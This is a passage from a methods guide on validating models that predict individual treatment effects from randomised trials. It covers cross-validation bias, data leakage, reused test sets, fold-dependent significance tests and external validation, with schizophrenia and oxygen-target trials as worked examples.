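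The same regressions found nothing reliable in the real trials. Aspirin may have no strong effect modifiers among the recorded characteristics, or the true relationship may have a form the regressions missed. In a second simulation, the researchers gave the methods only six characteristics, all of which barely influenced the effect, and every method they show failed. This resembles the result in the real trials, which makes the first explanation somewhat more likely.

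The second simulation is a harsh test, however, because the researchers compared the predictions with true effects that depended on all 20 characteristics, including the 14 they had withheld. Even a model that correctly estimated the average effect among patients with the same six recorded characteristics would have failed. A more useful simulation would have given the treatment an average benefit of 1.3 points with small differences between patients, and a control version would have had no differences. Both would show what scores to expect when a method works as well as the data allow.

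The study therefore can't show whether these methods would find large differences in another treatment's effect. In a doctoral thesis, Bouvier (2024) notes that models built on a single trial may overfit or miss important variables. Either problem can produce held-out scores near 0.5.

It does show that many of the methods predicted differences between patients that the evidence did not support. The negative pseudo R-squared values mean that the trial's average result would have given doctors more accurate estimates than most of the models did. This criticism holds even if aspirin's effect is the same for everyone. A hospital that followed the predictions would withhold aspirin from some patients it would help, as Chen and colleagues warn in the published version.

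### A simulation of more than 30 methods

In *Evaluating Predictive Modeling Strategies for Predicting Individual Treatment Effects in Precision Medicine*, Solano, Van Horn and Jaki (2026) compared more than 30 ways of building a T-learner on simulated patients. They varied the number of patients from 250 to 750, the number of characteristics from 5 to 45, the correlation between characteristics and the strength of the effect modification. They split each simulated data set in half for internal validation and generated new patients for external validation.

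The median prediction error, measured as a root mean squared error, was 0.51 in internal validation and 1.56 in external validation. Solano and colleagues conclude that internal validation gives optimistic results. But the two figures don't appear to measure the same thing. Some internal errors were as low as 0.03, which is possible only if the researchers compared predictions with the true effects. For external validation, their algorithm matches treated with untreated patients and compares predictions with the difference in outcomes within each pair. Each outcome includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between two outcomes has noise of

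√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41.

Even a perfect model would therefore have an external error of about 1.41, and the lowest the researchers report is 1.34. A model whose real error was 0.51 would have an external error of √(0.51² + 2), or 1.50. The change in measurement could account for nearly all the apparent threefold increase. Reviewers should look for the same problem in clinical papers, where using a different outcome, matching method or number of groups in the validation data can create or hide a gap in performance.

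Comparisons within the external tests are more informative. The methods predicted the direction of the effect correctly 59% of the time on average when the effects depended on interactions between characteristics, compared with 69% in the simpler external tests. The researchers also changed the sample sizes and the number of characteristics, so the interactions may not explain the whole drop.

Penalised regressions such as ridge and lasso were the most dependable across these tests. Single decision trees and one kernel method often had very large errors, and more flexible methods such as Bayesian trees did well only with strong effects and enough patients. The simulated effects were mostly linear, which favours regression, but real trials also provide some support for regression. Selby and colleagues found two reports that compared regression with machine learning for effect modelling, and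 regression did better in external validation in both.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence that their predictions are correct, because models trained on the same trial can make the same mistakes. In one simulated set of 250 patients, every method predicted the direction of the treatment effect correctly for 81 patients and incorrectly for 27. Agreement therefore can't replace results in held-out patients.

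## Avoiding inflated results from reused validation folds

Results in held-out patients are trustworthy only if those patients' data influenced neither the model nor the choice of results to report. Analysts can break this rule without noticing by reporting the score of whichever model did best in the validation folds, retesting on the same held-out patients after each revision of the model, or treating results from different folds as independent in a significance test even though each fold was used to train the models tested on the others.

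### Choosing the best score and then reporting it

Suppose an analyst tries 20 models, none of which can rank patients by benefit. Each has a true c-for-benefit of 0.50, and the cross-validated scores vary independently around that value with a standard error of 0.02. On average, the best of the 20 scores will be

0.50 + 1.87 × 0.02 ≈ 0.537,

where 1.87 is the expected value of the largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected best score is 0.523 with five models and 0.550 with 100. An analyst who reports only the winner presents it as a model that scores 0.537, but in new patients it will score 0.50 on average.

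The best held-out score in the International Stroke Trial was 0.524, which is close to what chance alone would produce, since the best of 17 useless, independent methods would score about 0.521.

The same inequality holds for any set of scores s₁ to sₖ:

E[max(s₁, …, sₖ)] ≥ max(E[s₁], …, E[sₖ]).

The gap is large when the scores are noisy and many models perform about equally well. It shrinks if one model is clearly better than the rest, or if the scores tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.75 between each pair of scores, the expected best score among the 20 useless models falls to 0.519. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* warns that the optimism can be considerable with fewer than a few hundred patients and many candidate models.

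Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the inflation from reused validation folds in simulated gene-expression data. Each data set had 40 samples in two classes and 6,000 genes, none of which differed between the classes. For each data set, they chose the classifier setting with the lowest cross-validated error. That error averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in nearly a fifth of the data sets, but the tuned classifiers were wrong 50% of the time on new samples.

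Trying several kinds of algorithm inflates results, just as trying several settings of one algorithm does. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, which compared 124 classifier variants, treats the two as separate sources of bias and advises against reporting only the best result.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation separates the patients who choose a model from those who score it. With five outer folds and 20 candidate models, the procedure is:

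1. Divide the patients at random into five outer folds, with the treatment arms balanced in each, and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the other four folds into inner folds, and use ordinary cross-validation on them to compare the 20 candidates.
3. Refit the winning candidate on all four folds and predict the treatment effect for each patient in the fold set aside.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with each of the other outer folds set aside. A different candidate may win each time.
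5. Calculate the reported measures from the outer folds only.
6. To build the final model, run the whole selection procedure once on all the patients.

The result estimates how well the whole procedure works, including model selection, not how well the particular model fitted in step 6 works. The formula in *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 model fits for five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidates. The extra work adds little when the analysts have fixed the model in advance and have a large, untouched test set.

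In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation removed the optimistic bias but slightly overestimated the error. It estimated an average error of 54.2% when the true error was 50.0%, and of 35.3% for another classifier whose true error was 32.0%. They attribute both gaps to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't explain the first gap, because more training data would not help when the classes don't differ. More probably, leaving out one sample left 19 in its class and 20 in the other, which biased the classifier towards the larger class. Larger outer folds with balanced treatment arms and outcomes avoid this.

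Sometimes the honest answer is that the data can't identify a winner. Guo and Gao (2026), in *Trustworthy Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators*, propose reporting a set of models that contains the most accurate candidate with, say, 95% probability. Their method compares two models by the difference in their squared errors,

E[(τ̂₁ − τ)²] − E[(τ̂₂ − τ)²] = E[τ̂₁² − τ̂₂² − 2(τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)·τ].

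The unknown τ² cancels, so the analyst only has to estimate an average that involves τ itself, which is possible with trial data. The candidate models must be trained on separate data. Guo and Gao also had to separate the data used to estimate the outcome models from the data used to weight the comparisons, because careless splitting made their method miss the best model too often. The method identifies only the best candidate, which may still be poor, so it makes sense to include a model that predicts the average effect for everyone.

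### Leakage before the data are split

Nested cross-validation works only if every step that learns from the data is done within the training folds. Leakage, where information from validation or test patients reaches the model before it is tested, often happens while analysts prepare the data.

Variable selection is the clearest case. Suppose a trial of 1,000 patients records 100 yes-or-no characteristics. Each divides the patients into equal halves, and none changes the effect of the drug. As in the earlier example, the difference in benefit between two halves has a standard error of 5.8 points. The largest of 100 such differences will average about 16 points by chance. If the analyst picks that characteristic before cross-validating, the difference across the five held-out folds will again be about 16 points, because together they contain the same patients who produced it. If the analyst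 repeats the search within each set of training folds, the held-out difference will average zero. Varma and Simon describe the same failure in gene-expression studies, where using all the samples to choose genes gave estimated error rates close to zero even when the classes did not differ.

Imputation, which fills in missing values with estimates, can also leak information about held-out patients. Replacing a missing blood test result with the average of all patients reveals very little about any of them. Much more leaks if the imputation model uses each patient's outcome. Patients who die of pneumonia tend to have more inflammation, so such a model fills in a higher inflammation marker for a held-out patient who died than for one who survived. The imputed value then contains information about the outcome used to test the treatment-effect model. To prevent this, the analyst should fit the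 imputation model on the training folds and apply it to held-out patients without using their outcomes. The same rule applies to scaling, cut-offs chosen from the data and corrections for batch effects.

All records from one patient must also stay on the same side of the split. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as only 30 independent units if the model is meant for new people. A hospital database that lists each admission separately poses the same problem.

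Leakage is common. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, cites a survey that found it in 294 machine-learning papers across 17 fields. The label-shuffling check from the previous section can expose it if the analyst shuffles the treatment labels before any variable selection and then repeats every step. If the difference in benefit among held-out patients, averaged over many shuffles, is still sizeable, information is leaking.

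### Returning to a held-out set after revising the model

Testing a model repeatedly on the same held-out patients can inflate its results. For example, an analyst might find a poor calibration slope, drop two variables and test again on the same patients. Their results have then guided the revision, even though none of them entered the training data. If five versions of a model have no real ranking ability and their tests are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one reaches significance at the 5% level.

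Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how far repeated use of held-out data can mislead. They generated 10,000 random variables and assigned random labels to 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records. Their simulated analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It appeared over 63% accurate in both sets, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new records.

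They proposed a "reusable holdout" that limits what the analyst learns from each test. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm calculates its average score in the training and held-out data.
2. If the two scores are close, the algorithm returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the held-out data roughly agree.
3. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
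4. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, but its estimates could be off by up to 0.04. That error is tolerable when measuring a classifier's accuracy, but an error of 4 percentage points in a treatment effect could be as large as the entire benefit.

The mathematical guarantee also requires far more data than a trial can provide. Under Dwork and colleagues' theorem, keeping 20 answers within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 4.5 million held-out patients, even with the smallest budget. The theorem covers scores between 0 and 1, but the patient scores used earlier to estimate treatment effects range from −2 to 2, which raises the requirement roughly sixteenfold. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the settings in their proof for direct use. The looser settings in their experiment worked, but the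 guarantee doesn't cover them.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to smaller medical data sets. The team included researchers from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software. Under their procedure, the developer learns only whether each revision passes. The developer can still use these results to choose later revisions, so there is one possible first revision, two possible second ones (one after a pass and one after a fail), four possible third ones, and so on. Over five rounds, that makes 31 possible tests. A simple correction would require each revision to reach a p-value below 0.05/31, or about 0.0016.

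Feng and colleagues make the correction less severe by passing on an approved revision's error allowance to later tests and by accounting for the similarity between successive models. In their experiments, their method controlled the error rate and approved substantially more good revisions than earlier methods. The developer must still decide in advance how many revisions to test and how to divide the error allowance. The method also can't make up for a test set that is too small to detect an improvement.

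Sunaryono measured how often model updates fail when the same validation data are used both to choose and to approve them. In 12 clinical prediction tasks, 20% of the approved updates were false improvements, meaning they were no better than the old model on data held out from the start. Across the study's five collections of tasks, 38% to 64% of updates with a validation gain of half a percentage point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those with gains above two points. These models predict outcomes, which is usually easier than predicting treatment effects, so the failure rate for treatment-effect models may well be higher.

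Sunaryono's remedy is to choose each update on two folds and test it on a third, rotating the folds. The method accepts an update only if a cautious estimate of its gain, the lower end of a bootstrap interval obtained by resampling the data, exceeds a preset margin. No false improvements remained among the accepted clinical updates. However, the 12 tasks came from only six data sources, and the reduction in false improvements was no longer statistically clear when Sunaryono analysed it by source.

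For a single trial, the practical choice is still to use the test set only once. If the results lead to a revision, testing the revised model requires new patients.

### Why folds that train one another give false positives

Nested cross-validation gives a nearly unbiased estimate of performance, but it does not supply a valid significance test. To test for effect modification, analysts often rank the patients in each fold with a model trained on the other folds, and compare the treatment effect in the top half with that in the bottom half. They divide each fold's difference by its standard error to get T₁ to T_K, and combine them as

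T = (T₁ + … + T_K) / √K.

The folds are not independent, because each one helps to rank the patients in the others. This dependence matters most when treatment effects do not vary. In that case, if the folds were independent, T would follow a standard normal distribution, and values beyond ±1.96 would occur 5% of the time.

Suppose a trial has two folds, the model ranks patients by age alone, and age does not change the drug's effect. By chance, older and younger patients differ in observed benefit by 6 points in fold A and by 4 points in fold B. Either difference can go in either direction:

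| Older minus younger, fold A | Older minus younger, fold B | Ranked first in A (learned from B) | Ranked first in B (learned from A) | Top minus bottom, A | Top minus bottom, B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | +4 | Older | Older | +6 | +4 | +5 |
| +6 | −4 | Younger | Older | −6 | −4 | −5 |
| −6 | +4 | Older | Younger | −6 | −4 | −5 |
| −6 | −4 | Younger | Younger | +6 | +4 | +5 |

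The two folds always err in the same direction. If the folds were independent, their errors would partly cancel half the time, giving an average of +1 or −1. Here they never cancel, so extreme averages are too common. The average over the four rows is still zero, so the estimate can be unbiased even though the test is wrong.

When age strongly changes the effect, the same patients rank first in both folds, and chance variation in one fold no longer alters the ranking in the other, so the usual test is valid. Without effect modification, the ranking is due to chance, however large the trial is.

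### Sequential validation and repeated splits

Wager (2024), in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*, compared three ways of combining the folds in simulated trials of 1,000 patients with ten characteristics each. He used five folds and ranked the patients with causal forests. In one setting, the treatment had no effect on anyone. In the other, the benefit rose with one characteristic in half of the patients and was zero in the rest.

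| Method | False positives (nominal 5%) | Power when effects vary |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test, treating folds as independent | 9.68% | 83.40% |
| Median of the five p-values | 0.16% | 21.14% |
| Sequential validation | 5.21% | 65.52% |

The usual test produced almost twice as many false positives as it should, so comparing its higher power with that of other tests is unfair. Taking the median p-value avoids excess false positives but loses power, because each p-value comes from only 200 patients and five modest differences in the same direction can't together produce a significant result.

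Sequential validation trains a model on the first fold and tests it on the second, then trains on the first two and tests on the third, and so on. The analyst adds up the four test results and divides by √4. Later folds never affect how patients in earlier folds are ranked, so if effects don't vary, each result averages zero regardless of what happened in the folds before it. However, the first fold is used only for training, and the early models learn from few patients. The power of 65.52% was also obtained under favorable conditions, since the true difference between the two halves of patients was twice the average effect.

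Wager wrote in response to the paper that introduced sorted-group effects. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to: Comments on "Fisher-Schultz Lecture"*, pointed out that their own proposal was not the median of five folds but the median over many random splits of the data. They reran Wager's simulation with three folds, once with a single random split and once with 100:

| Method | One split: false positives | One split: power | 100 splits: false positives | 100 splits: power |
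|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 8.40% | 81.01% | 0.81% | 84.25% |
| Train on two thirds, test on one third | 5.11% | 44.73% | 0.00% | 41.11% |
| Sequential validation | 4.65% | 62.71% | 0.03% | 64.68% |

Repeating the splits made every method more conservative, and the usual test performed best. Chernozhukov and colleagues don't expect the test to perform as well for other questions about how effects vary, or when the true effects are harder to learn.

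Repeated splits also protect against a less visible form of selection, in which an analyst tries several random seeds, each dividing the patients differently, and keeps the most favourable result. In the reply's simulation of this, with five seeds and a treatment that had no effect, the average estimated difference between high-ranked and low-ranked patients rose from zero to 0.14 standard deviations of the outcome under the single-split method from *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*. With the median of 100 splits, it rose to only 0.03.

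### A counterexample and joint calibration

In November 2026, He and Yan showed in *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* that the usual test isn't guaranteed to be valid when no effect exists, even in very large samples and with an algorithm that learns the effect is zero everywhere. All the predicted effects may shrink towards zero, but tiny differences due to noise still decide which patients rank in the top half. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe the test as valid in this case because a good algorithm will learn that there is no effect.

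He and Yan simulated 6,000 patients with one characteristic and no effect modification. The table gives the percentage of false positives at a nominal 5%:

| Folds | Usual test | Test with the exact variance | Joint calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 11.2% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 15.2% | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 19.3% | 7.7% | 4.8% |

Adding folds makes the usual test worse. Correcting the variance doesn't fully solve the problem, because the test statistic is not normally distributed. With two folds, its distribution has two peaks, as the age example suggests. The distribution is closer to normal when the model uses many characteristics, but in He and Yan's main model the variance is still about 64% too large, whatever the number of folds. This implies a false-positive rate of about 12.5%.

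Their one-characteristic model is also a counterexample to a theorem in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*. The theorem states that cross-fitted sorted-group effects, divided by their true standard error, follow a normal distribution in large samples. It assumes that the average effect within any range of predicted scores converges quickly as the training data grow. When the treatment affects nobody, that average is always zero, so the assumption holds. But however much the training data grow, the model ranks patients with high values first half the time and patients with low values first the other half.

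An analysis that relied on the theorem may still have reported a real effect, even though the theorem fails. The paper's own method estimates the variance cautiously, and it gave false positives in only 0.40% of simulations in the reply by Chernozhukov and colleagues. But its confidence intervals lose their general mathematical justification when effects vary little or not at all.

Joint calibration keeps the usual test statistic but compares it with a more suitable distribution:

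1. For each fold, calculate the quantities that help to rank the other folds and the quantities that measure the difference in effect within the fold. Estimate from the patient data how they vary together.
2. Simulate both sets of quantities many times, say 999, with no effect modification. Apply the same ranking rule to each simulation and calculate the test statistic.
3. See how extreme the real statistic is among the simulated ones. With more than two folds, He and Yan recommend using the 2.5% in each tail as cut-offs, because a symmetric cut-off loses power.

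The calculation takes milliseconds and requires no refitting. So far it works only for rules that choose from a fixed list of rankings, such as "older patients first" or "heavier patients first", so it does not cover causal forests. For a forest, an analyst can shuffle the treatment labels within each fold, refit the model, recalculate the statistic and repeat this several hundred times. This randomisation test is exact if the treatment affects nobody. In He and Yan's simulations with simpler models, it also kept the false positive rate near 5% when individual effects varied but were unrelated to the recorded characteristics. Sequential validation is an alternative that needs less computation.

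The clinical evidence comes from one trial, ACTG 175, in which 1,054 people with HIV received zidovudine alone or with didanosine. Using these data, He and Yan kept the patients' real characteristics and changes in CD4 count, a measure of immune function, but reassigned the treatment labels at random, so any significant result was a false positive. When the model chose among five characteristics, the usual test gave false positives in 8.6% of runs with two folds and 11.5% with five. Joint calibration gave 5.6% and 5.7%. When a regression used all 16 characteristics, the usual test's rates were 11.3% and 13.1%, and a separate variance correction reduced them to 4.4% and 5.2%.

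With the real treatment labels, neither the usual test nor joint calibration found effect modification in ACTG 175. In an e-mail marketing experiment, joint calibration raised the p-value from 0.035 to 0.065, so the result was no longer significant at the 0.05 level. The work by He and Yan therefore shows that the usual test is unreliable with real patient data, but not that it has misled a published clinical analysis.

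Tests that don't learn a ranking of patients avoid the problem. *A Machine-Learning-Compatible Omnibus Test for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2026) describes one that subtracts the average effect and checks whether what remains is related to patient characteristics. A significant result is evidence that effects vary, but it doesn't show that a particular model can identify who benefits.

### What to ask about every use of the data

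A reviewer should trace the patients from the raw data to the final p-value and ask the following questions at each step:

| Use of the data | Question | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing values, scaling, choosing variables | Did any step use held-out patients or their outcomes? | The analysts repeated every step within the training folds |
| Dividing the patients | Can records from one patient fall on both sides? | The analysts split by patient, or by hospital if the model is meant for new hospitals |
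| Choosing the model | How many models, settings and outcomes did the analysts try, including those they don't report? | They give a full count and used nested cross-validation or a separate test set |
| Revising the model | How often did anyone see test results before the final version? | Never, or under a rule fixed in advance |
| Testing for effect modification | Did the folds train one another? | The test allows for it, or the analysts used a separate test set |
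| Setting the random seed | Do the results change with another split? | They report the median and range over many splits |

If a paper doesn't report how many models the analysts tried, the reviewer can work out how many it would take for chance to explain the result. A c-for-benefit of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.02 is 2.5 standard errors above 0.50. The best of about 100 useless models would score that high on average, and an automated search can try that many settings in an afternoon.

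## Testing the model in other trials and hospitals

Nested cross-validation and an untouched test set guard against chance findings. But when all the data come from one trial, the test patients have the same doctors, drug doses and entry criteria as the training patients. External validation shows whether the model's predictions hold when those conditions change.

### Why a sound model can fail elsewhere

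Suppose a hospital runs a large trial of a drug for pneumonia. The drug lowers the risk of death by 10 points in bacterial infections and does nothing in viral ones, but the records contain only the patient's age. Among the hospital's 70-year-olds, 60% of infections are bacterial, so the CATE at that age is 6 points, and a well-built model predicts it correctly. The model will also predict 6 points for a 70-year-old in any other hospital, where the truth may differ:

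| What is different in the new hospital | Predicted benefit at age 70 | True benefit at age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| More of its patients are old | 6 points | 6 points |
| Only 20% of infections are bacterial | 6 points | 2 points |
| Better usual care halves the risk of death, and the drug's relative effect is the same | 6 points | 3 points |
| Half the patients start the drug too late for it to work | 6 points | 3 points |

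In the first hospital, the average benefit changes but the individual predictions stay correct, provided the training data included enough older patients. In the other three, the predictions are wrong even though the model didn't overfit. If the decision threshold is 5 points, following those predictions would lead to prescribing a drug that isn't worth giving.

The second row shows the problem that is hardest to detect. If u is an unrecorded effect modifier, the CATE in hospital H is

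τ_H(x) = Σ τ(x, u) · P_H(u | x), summed over the values of u.

A model is transportable if its predictions stay correct in the new setting. This requires this average to be the same there. Randomisation doesn't ensure that, because it balances u only between the arms of one trial, and two well-run trials can still enrol patients with different values of u. A model also can't learn from a single trial how the effect depends on something that never varied in it, such as the dose.

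A model's c-for-benefit can be lower in new patients even if the treatment effects haven't changed, because even a correct model scores lower when patients' true benefits vary less. An analyst can check for this by reweighting held-out patients from the development trial until their recorded characteristics match those of the new patients, then recalculating the score. If the reweighted score falls as much as the score in the new patients did, the mix of patients can explain the whole drop. Any further drop in the new patients suggests different effects, different measurement or chance.

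### Designs for an external test

These designs run from the weakest to the strongest, according to how much changes between training and testing:

| Design | What is new in the test | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Later patients at the same hospitals | Changes over time in patients and care | Whether the model works anywhere else |
| Hospitals left out of the development data | Local patients, staff and equipment | The protocol that all the hospitals shared |
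| Leave-one-trial-out | Entry criteria, doses and protocol | The final model, which analysts refit on all the trials |
| A wholly separate trial | All of these, and often the research team and data definitions | Which of the differences caused a failure |

*Therapeutic target of high fresh frozen plasma to red blood cell ratio* uses the first design. The researchers trained a causal forest on trauma patients treated between 2019 and 2021 and tested it on patients from 2022 and 2023. This design suits a hospital that will use a model only on its own patients. The stroke study by Chen and colleagues came close to the last design by testing models across two trials, but those models had already failed within each trial.

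In leave-one-trial-out validation, the analyst trains the model on all the trials but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each trial. The variation between trials matters as much as the average. Suppose five left-out trials give calibration slopes of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.4. The average is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.4. But a hospital wants to know what to expect in the next setting, and that range is wider:

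0.8 ± 2.78 × 0.47 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ −0.6 to 2.2,

where 0.47 is the standard deviation of the five slopes and 2.78 is the multiplier for five observations. The predictions could be excellent in the next trial or worse than useless. Even this range is approximate, because the five models share most of their training data.

Even a well-designed external test can't remove confounding from the data, because doctors in different hospitals tend to make similar choices. *Impact of post-transfusion hemoglobin levels on survival in critically Ill patients* estimated which haemoglobin level after a transfusion is associated with the lowest mortality. The estimate was 11.0 g/dL in the training data, 10.9 in the test data and 11.0 in an external data set. However, patients who keep bleeding have low haemoglobin after a transfusion and die more often in any hospital. If the model hasn't fully adjusted for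 this, the same bias will appear in all three data sets. The strongest external test therefore uses a randomised trial.

Whatever the design, the procedure is much the same:

1. Freeze the model, including its cut-offs and its rules for missing values and unit conversions.
2. Write down how the new trial's treatment, comparator, outcome and follow-up differ from the original's.
3. Match the variables, and count the patients whose values fall outside the range of the training data.
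4. Compare the arms within groups formed by the original cut-offs, and report the four results recommended earlier before adjusting anything.
5. If the model needs recalibration, adjust it on one part of the new data and test it on another.

### Five schizophrenia trials

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) shows clearly how the choice of design changes a result. It used five international trials that randomised people with schizophrenia to an antipsychotic drug or placebo. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. The analysis covered 1,513 patients with results at four weeks, only 99 of them from the trial in older adults.

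The models were penalised regressions with 217 predictors, among them symptom scores, psychiatric history, blood tests and interactions with treatment. They predicted whether a patient would be in remission after four weeks. Chekroud and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy,

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2,

where sensitivity is the share of remissions that the model predicted and specificity is the share of non-remissions that it predicted. Guessing gives 0.50.

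| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within each trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Overfitting accounted for more than half of the models' apparent advantage over guessing, which fell from 22 points to 10 when they were cross-validated within their own trials. It then fell from 10 to 4 in other trials. The cross-validated accuracy of 0.60 is probably a little too high as well, because Chekroud and colleagues tried 400 penalty settings for each model and reported the cross-validated score of the best one. Nested cross-validation prevents this kind of reuse. The table therefore probably overstates how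 much accuracy the models lost in other trials.

Pooling four trials gave the algorithm more patients and more variety to learn from, but it performed no better than when trained on one. Similarity between trials did not help much either. The few pairs of trials in which the algorithm performed better than chance all involved adults, but which pairs these were changed when the researchers changed the definition of a good outcome.

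Balanced accuracy may exaggerate the failure somewhat, because it depends on a cut-off. Remission rates ran from 24% in the older adults to 47% in the first-episode trial. A model that ranks patients correctly but underestimates their chances of remission can put nearly everyone below the cut-off and score about 0.50. The cut-off can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern was the same for the percentage change in symptoms, an outcome with no cut-off. Random forests gave the same pattern, with even more overfitting.

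Chekroud and colleagues offer several possible reasons. "Schizophrenia" covers people at different stages of illness, and the trials may have recruited them differently. The data didn't include patients' social circumstances, which have predicted outcomes in first-episode psychosis. Different antipsychotics may also work differently. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that prediction will be even harder in ordinary clinics, because the trials had multinational sponsors, similar protocols and the same symptom scale.

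These models predicted remission, not treatment effect. The trials were randomised, so their data could have supported a test of predicted benefit, but the published scores don't provide one. The warning about design still applies to treatment-effect models, probably more strongly.

### A model for oxygen targets

Few treatment-effect models have been tested in a separate randomised trial. The best-known model that has been tested this way concerns oxygen for patients on ventilators. Too little oxygen damages organs and too much may also do harm, but trials comparing lower with higher targets have found similar mortality on average. In *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults*, Buell, Spicer and colleagues (2024) examined whether the best target depends on the patient. Their model is the one whose claim Selby and colleagues rated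 credible.

The researchers trained the model on 1,682 patients from PILOT, a trial at one American medical centre, leaving out a group with an intermediate target. They compared six algorithms by cross-validation within PILOT and kept the best, an R-learner built from boosted decision trees. They averaged five versions of it with different random seeds, then applied the averaged model to all 965 patients of ICU-ROX, a trial in 21 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand. In the main analysis, they tested only this algorithm on ICU-ROX, so its result there wasn't picked as the best of several.

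For the ICU-ROX patients, the predicted effect of the lower target on 28-day mortality ranged from a reduction of 27.2 percentage points to an increase of 34.4. A range this wide is not by itself evidence of effect modification, and not every model produces one. *Differentiated effect of hypothermia versus normothermia after cardiac arrest by neurological status* fitted causal forests to two trials of cooling, and the predicted effects in each trial spanned only about 1 point.

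The evidence lies in the comparison of randomised arms within thirds of the predicted effect:

| Third of ICU-ROX patients | Deaths, lower target | Deaths, higher target | Observed benefit of lower target (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to gain from a lower target | 54 of 165 (32.7%) | 61 of 157 (38.9%) | 6.1 points (−4.3 to 16.5) |
| Predicted to do about equally well | 47 of 164 (28.7%) | 45 of 158 (28.5%) | −0.2 points (−10.0 to 9.6) |
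| Predicted to gain from a higher target | 51 of 155 (32.9%) | 33 of 166 (19.9%) | −13.0 points (−22.6 to −3.5) |

The effects were in the predicted order, and the test for effect modification gave P = 0.02. This is much better evidence than there was for any of the models in the stroke study. The gap between the first and last thirds was 19 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 33. Only the last third had a clear effect. For patients whom the model would move to a lower target, the trial results are consistent with anything from a large benefit to a modest harm.

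C-for-benefit was 0.55, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.60. If the three groups had exactly the effects in the table, even a model that sorted every patient into the right group would score only about 0.56 by the formula of Hoogland and colleagues. Buell and colleagues also describe the model as well calibrated, after comparing average predicted and observed effects in each third. The intervals extend about 10 points on either side, so that comparison could miss a large error. It also can't test a prediction of −34 points for one person.

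### What the 6.4-point reduction means

Buell and colleagues estimate that mortality would have been 6.4 points lower (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9) if every ICU-ROX patient had received the target the model favoured "rather than the randomly assigned" one. The deaths in each third allow a rough check:

| Oxygen target given | Estimated 28-day mortality |
|---|---|
| The opposite of the model's advice | 33.4% |
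| Lower target for everyone | 31.4% |
| As randomised in the trial | 30.2% |
| Higher target for everyone | 29.1% |
| The model's advice | 27.1% |

The 6.4 points appear to be the difference between following the advice and doing the opposite. About half the patients received the recommended target by chance, so the improvement on what happened in the trial is about 3.1 points. Compared with a higher target for everyone, the improvement is 2.0 points. All of that gain comes from the first third of patients, so its interval is that group's interval divided by three, −1.4 to 5.5 points, which includes zero. A hospital that already uses higher targets therefore can't conclude from ICU-ROX that the model would save lives. Compared with a lower target for everyone, the gain is 4.3 points and statistically clearer.

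The review *Heterogeneity of treatment effect* has since repeated the larger figure without this context. It describes the figure as a possible reduction among participants in both trials, but the estimate covers only ICU-ROX.

### How far the two oxygen trials match

PILOT and ICU-ROX used the same names for different oxygen targets. PILOT aimed for a blood oxygen saturation of 88% to 92% in the lower group and 96% to 100% in the higher group, so the ranges did not overlap. In ICU-ROX, the lower group's range was about 91% to 96%, and clinicians could choose any saturation from 91% to 100% in the higher group. The lower target in ICU-ROX therefore resembles the target of PILOT's intermediate group, which the researchers dropped.

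A weaker contrast between treatments should produce smaller effects, so the 19-point gap in ICU-ROX is surprising. Either the pattern is strong enough to appear even when the treatments differ less, or chance enlarged the gap, as often happens when a small trial gives a significant result. A model trained on PILOT can't identify which saturation within a broad range is best for a patient.

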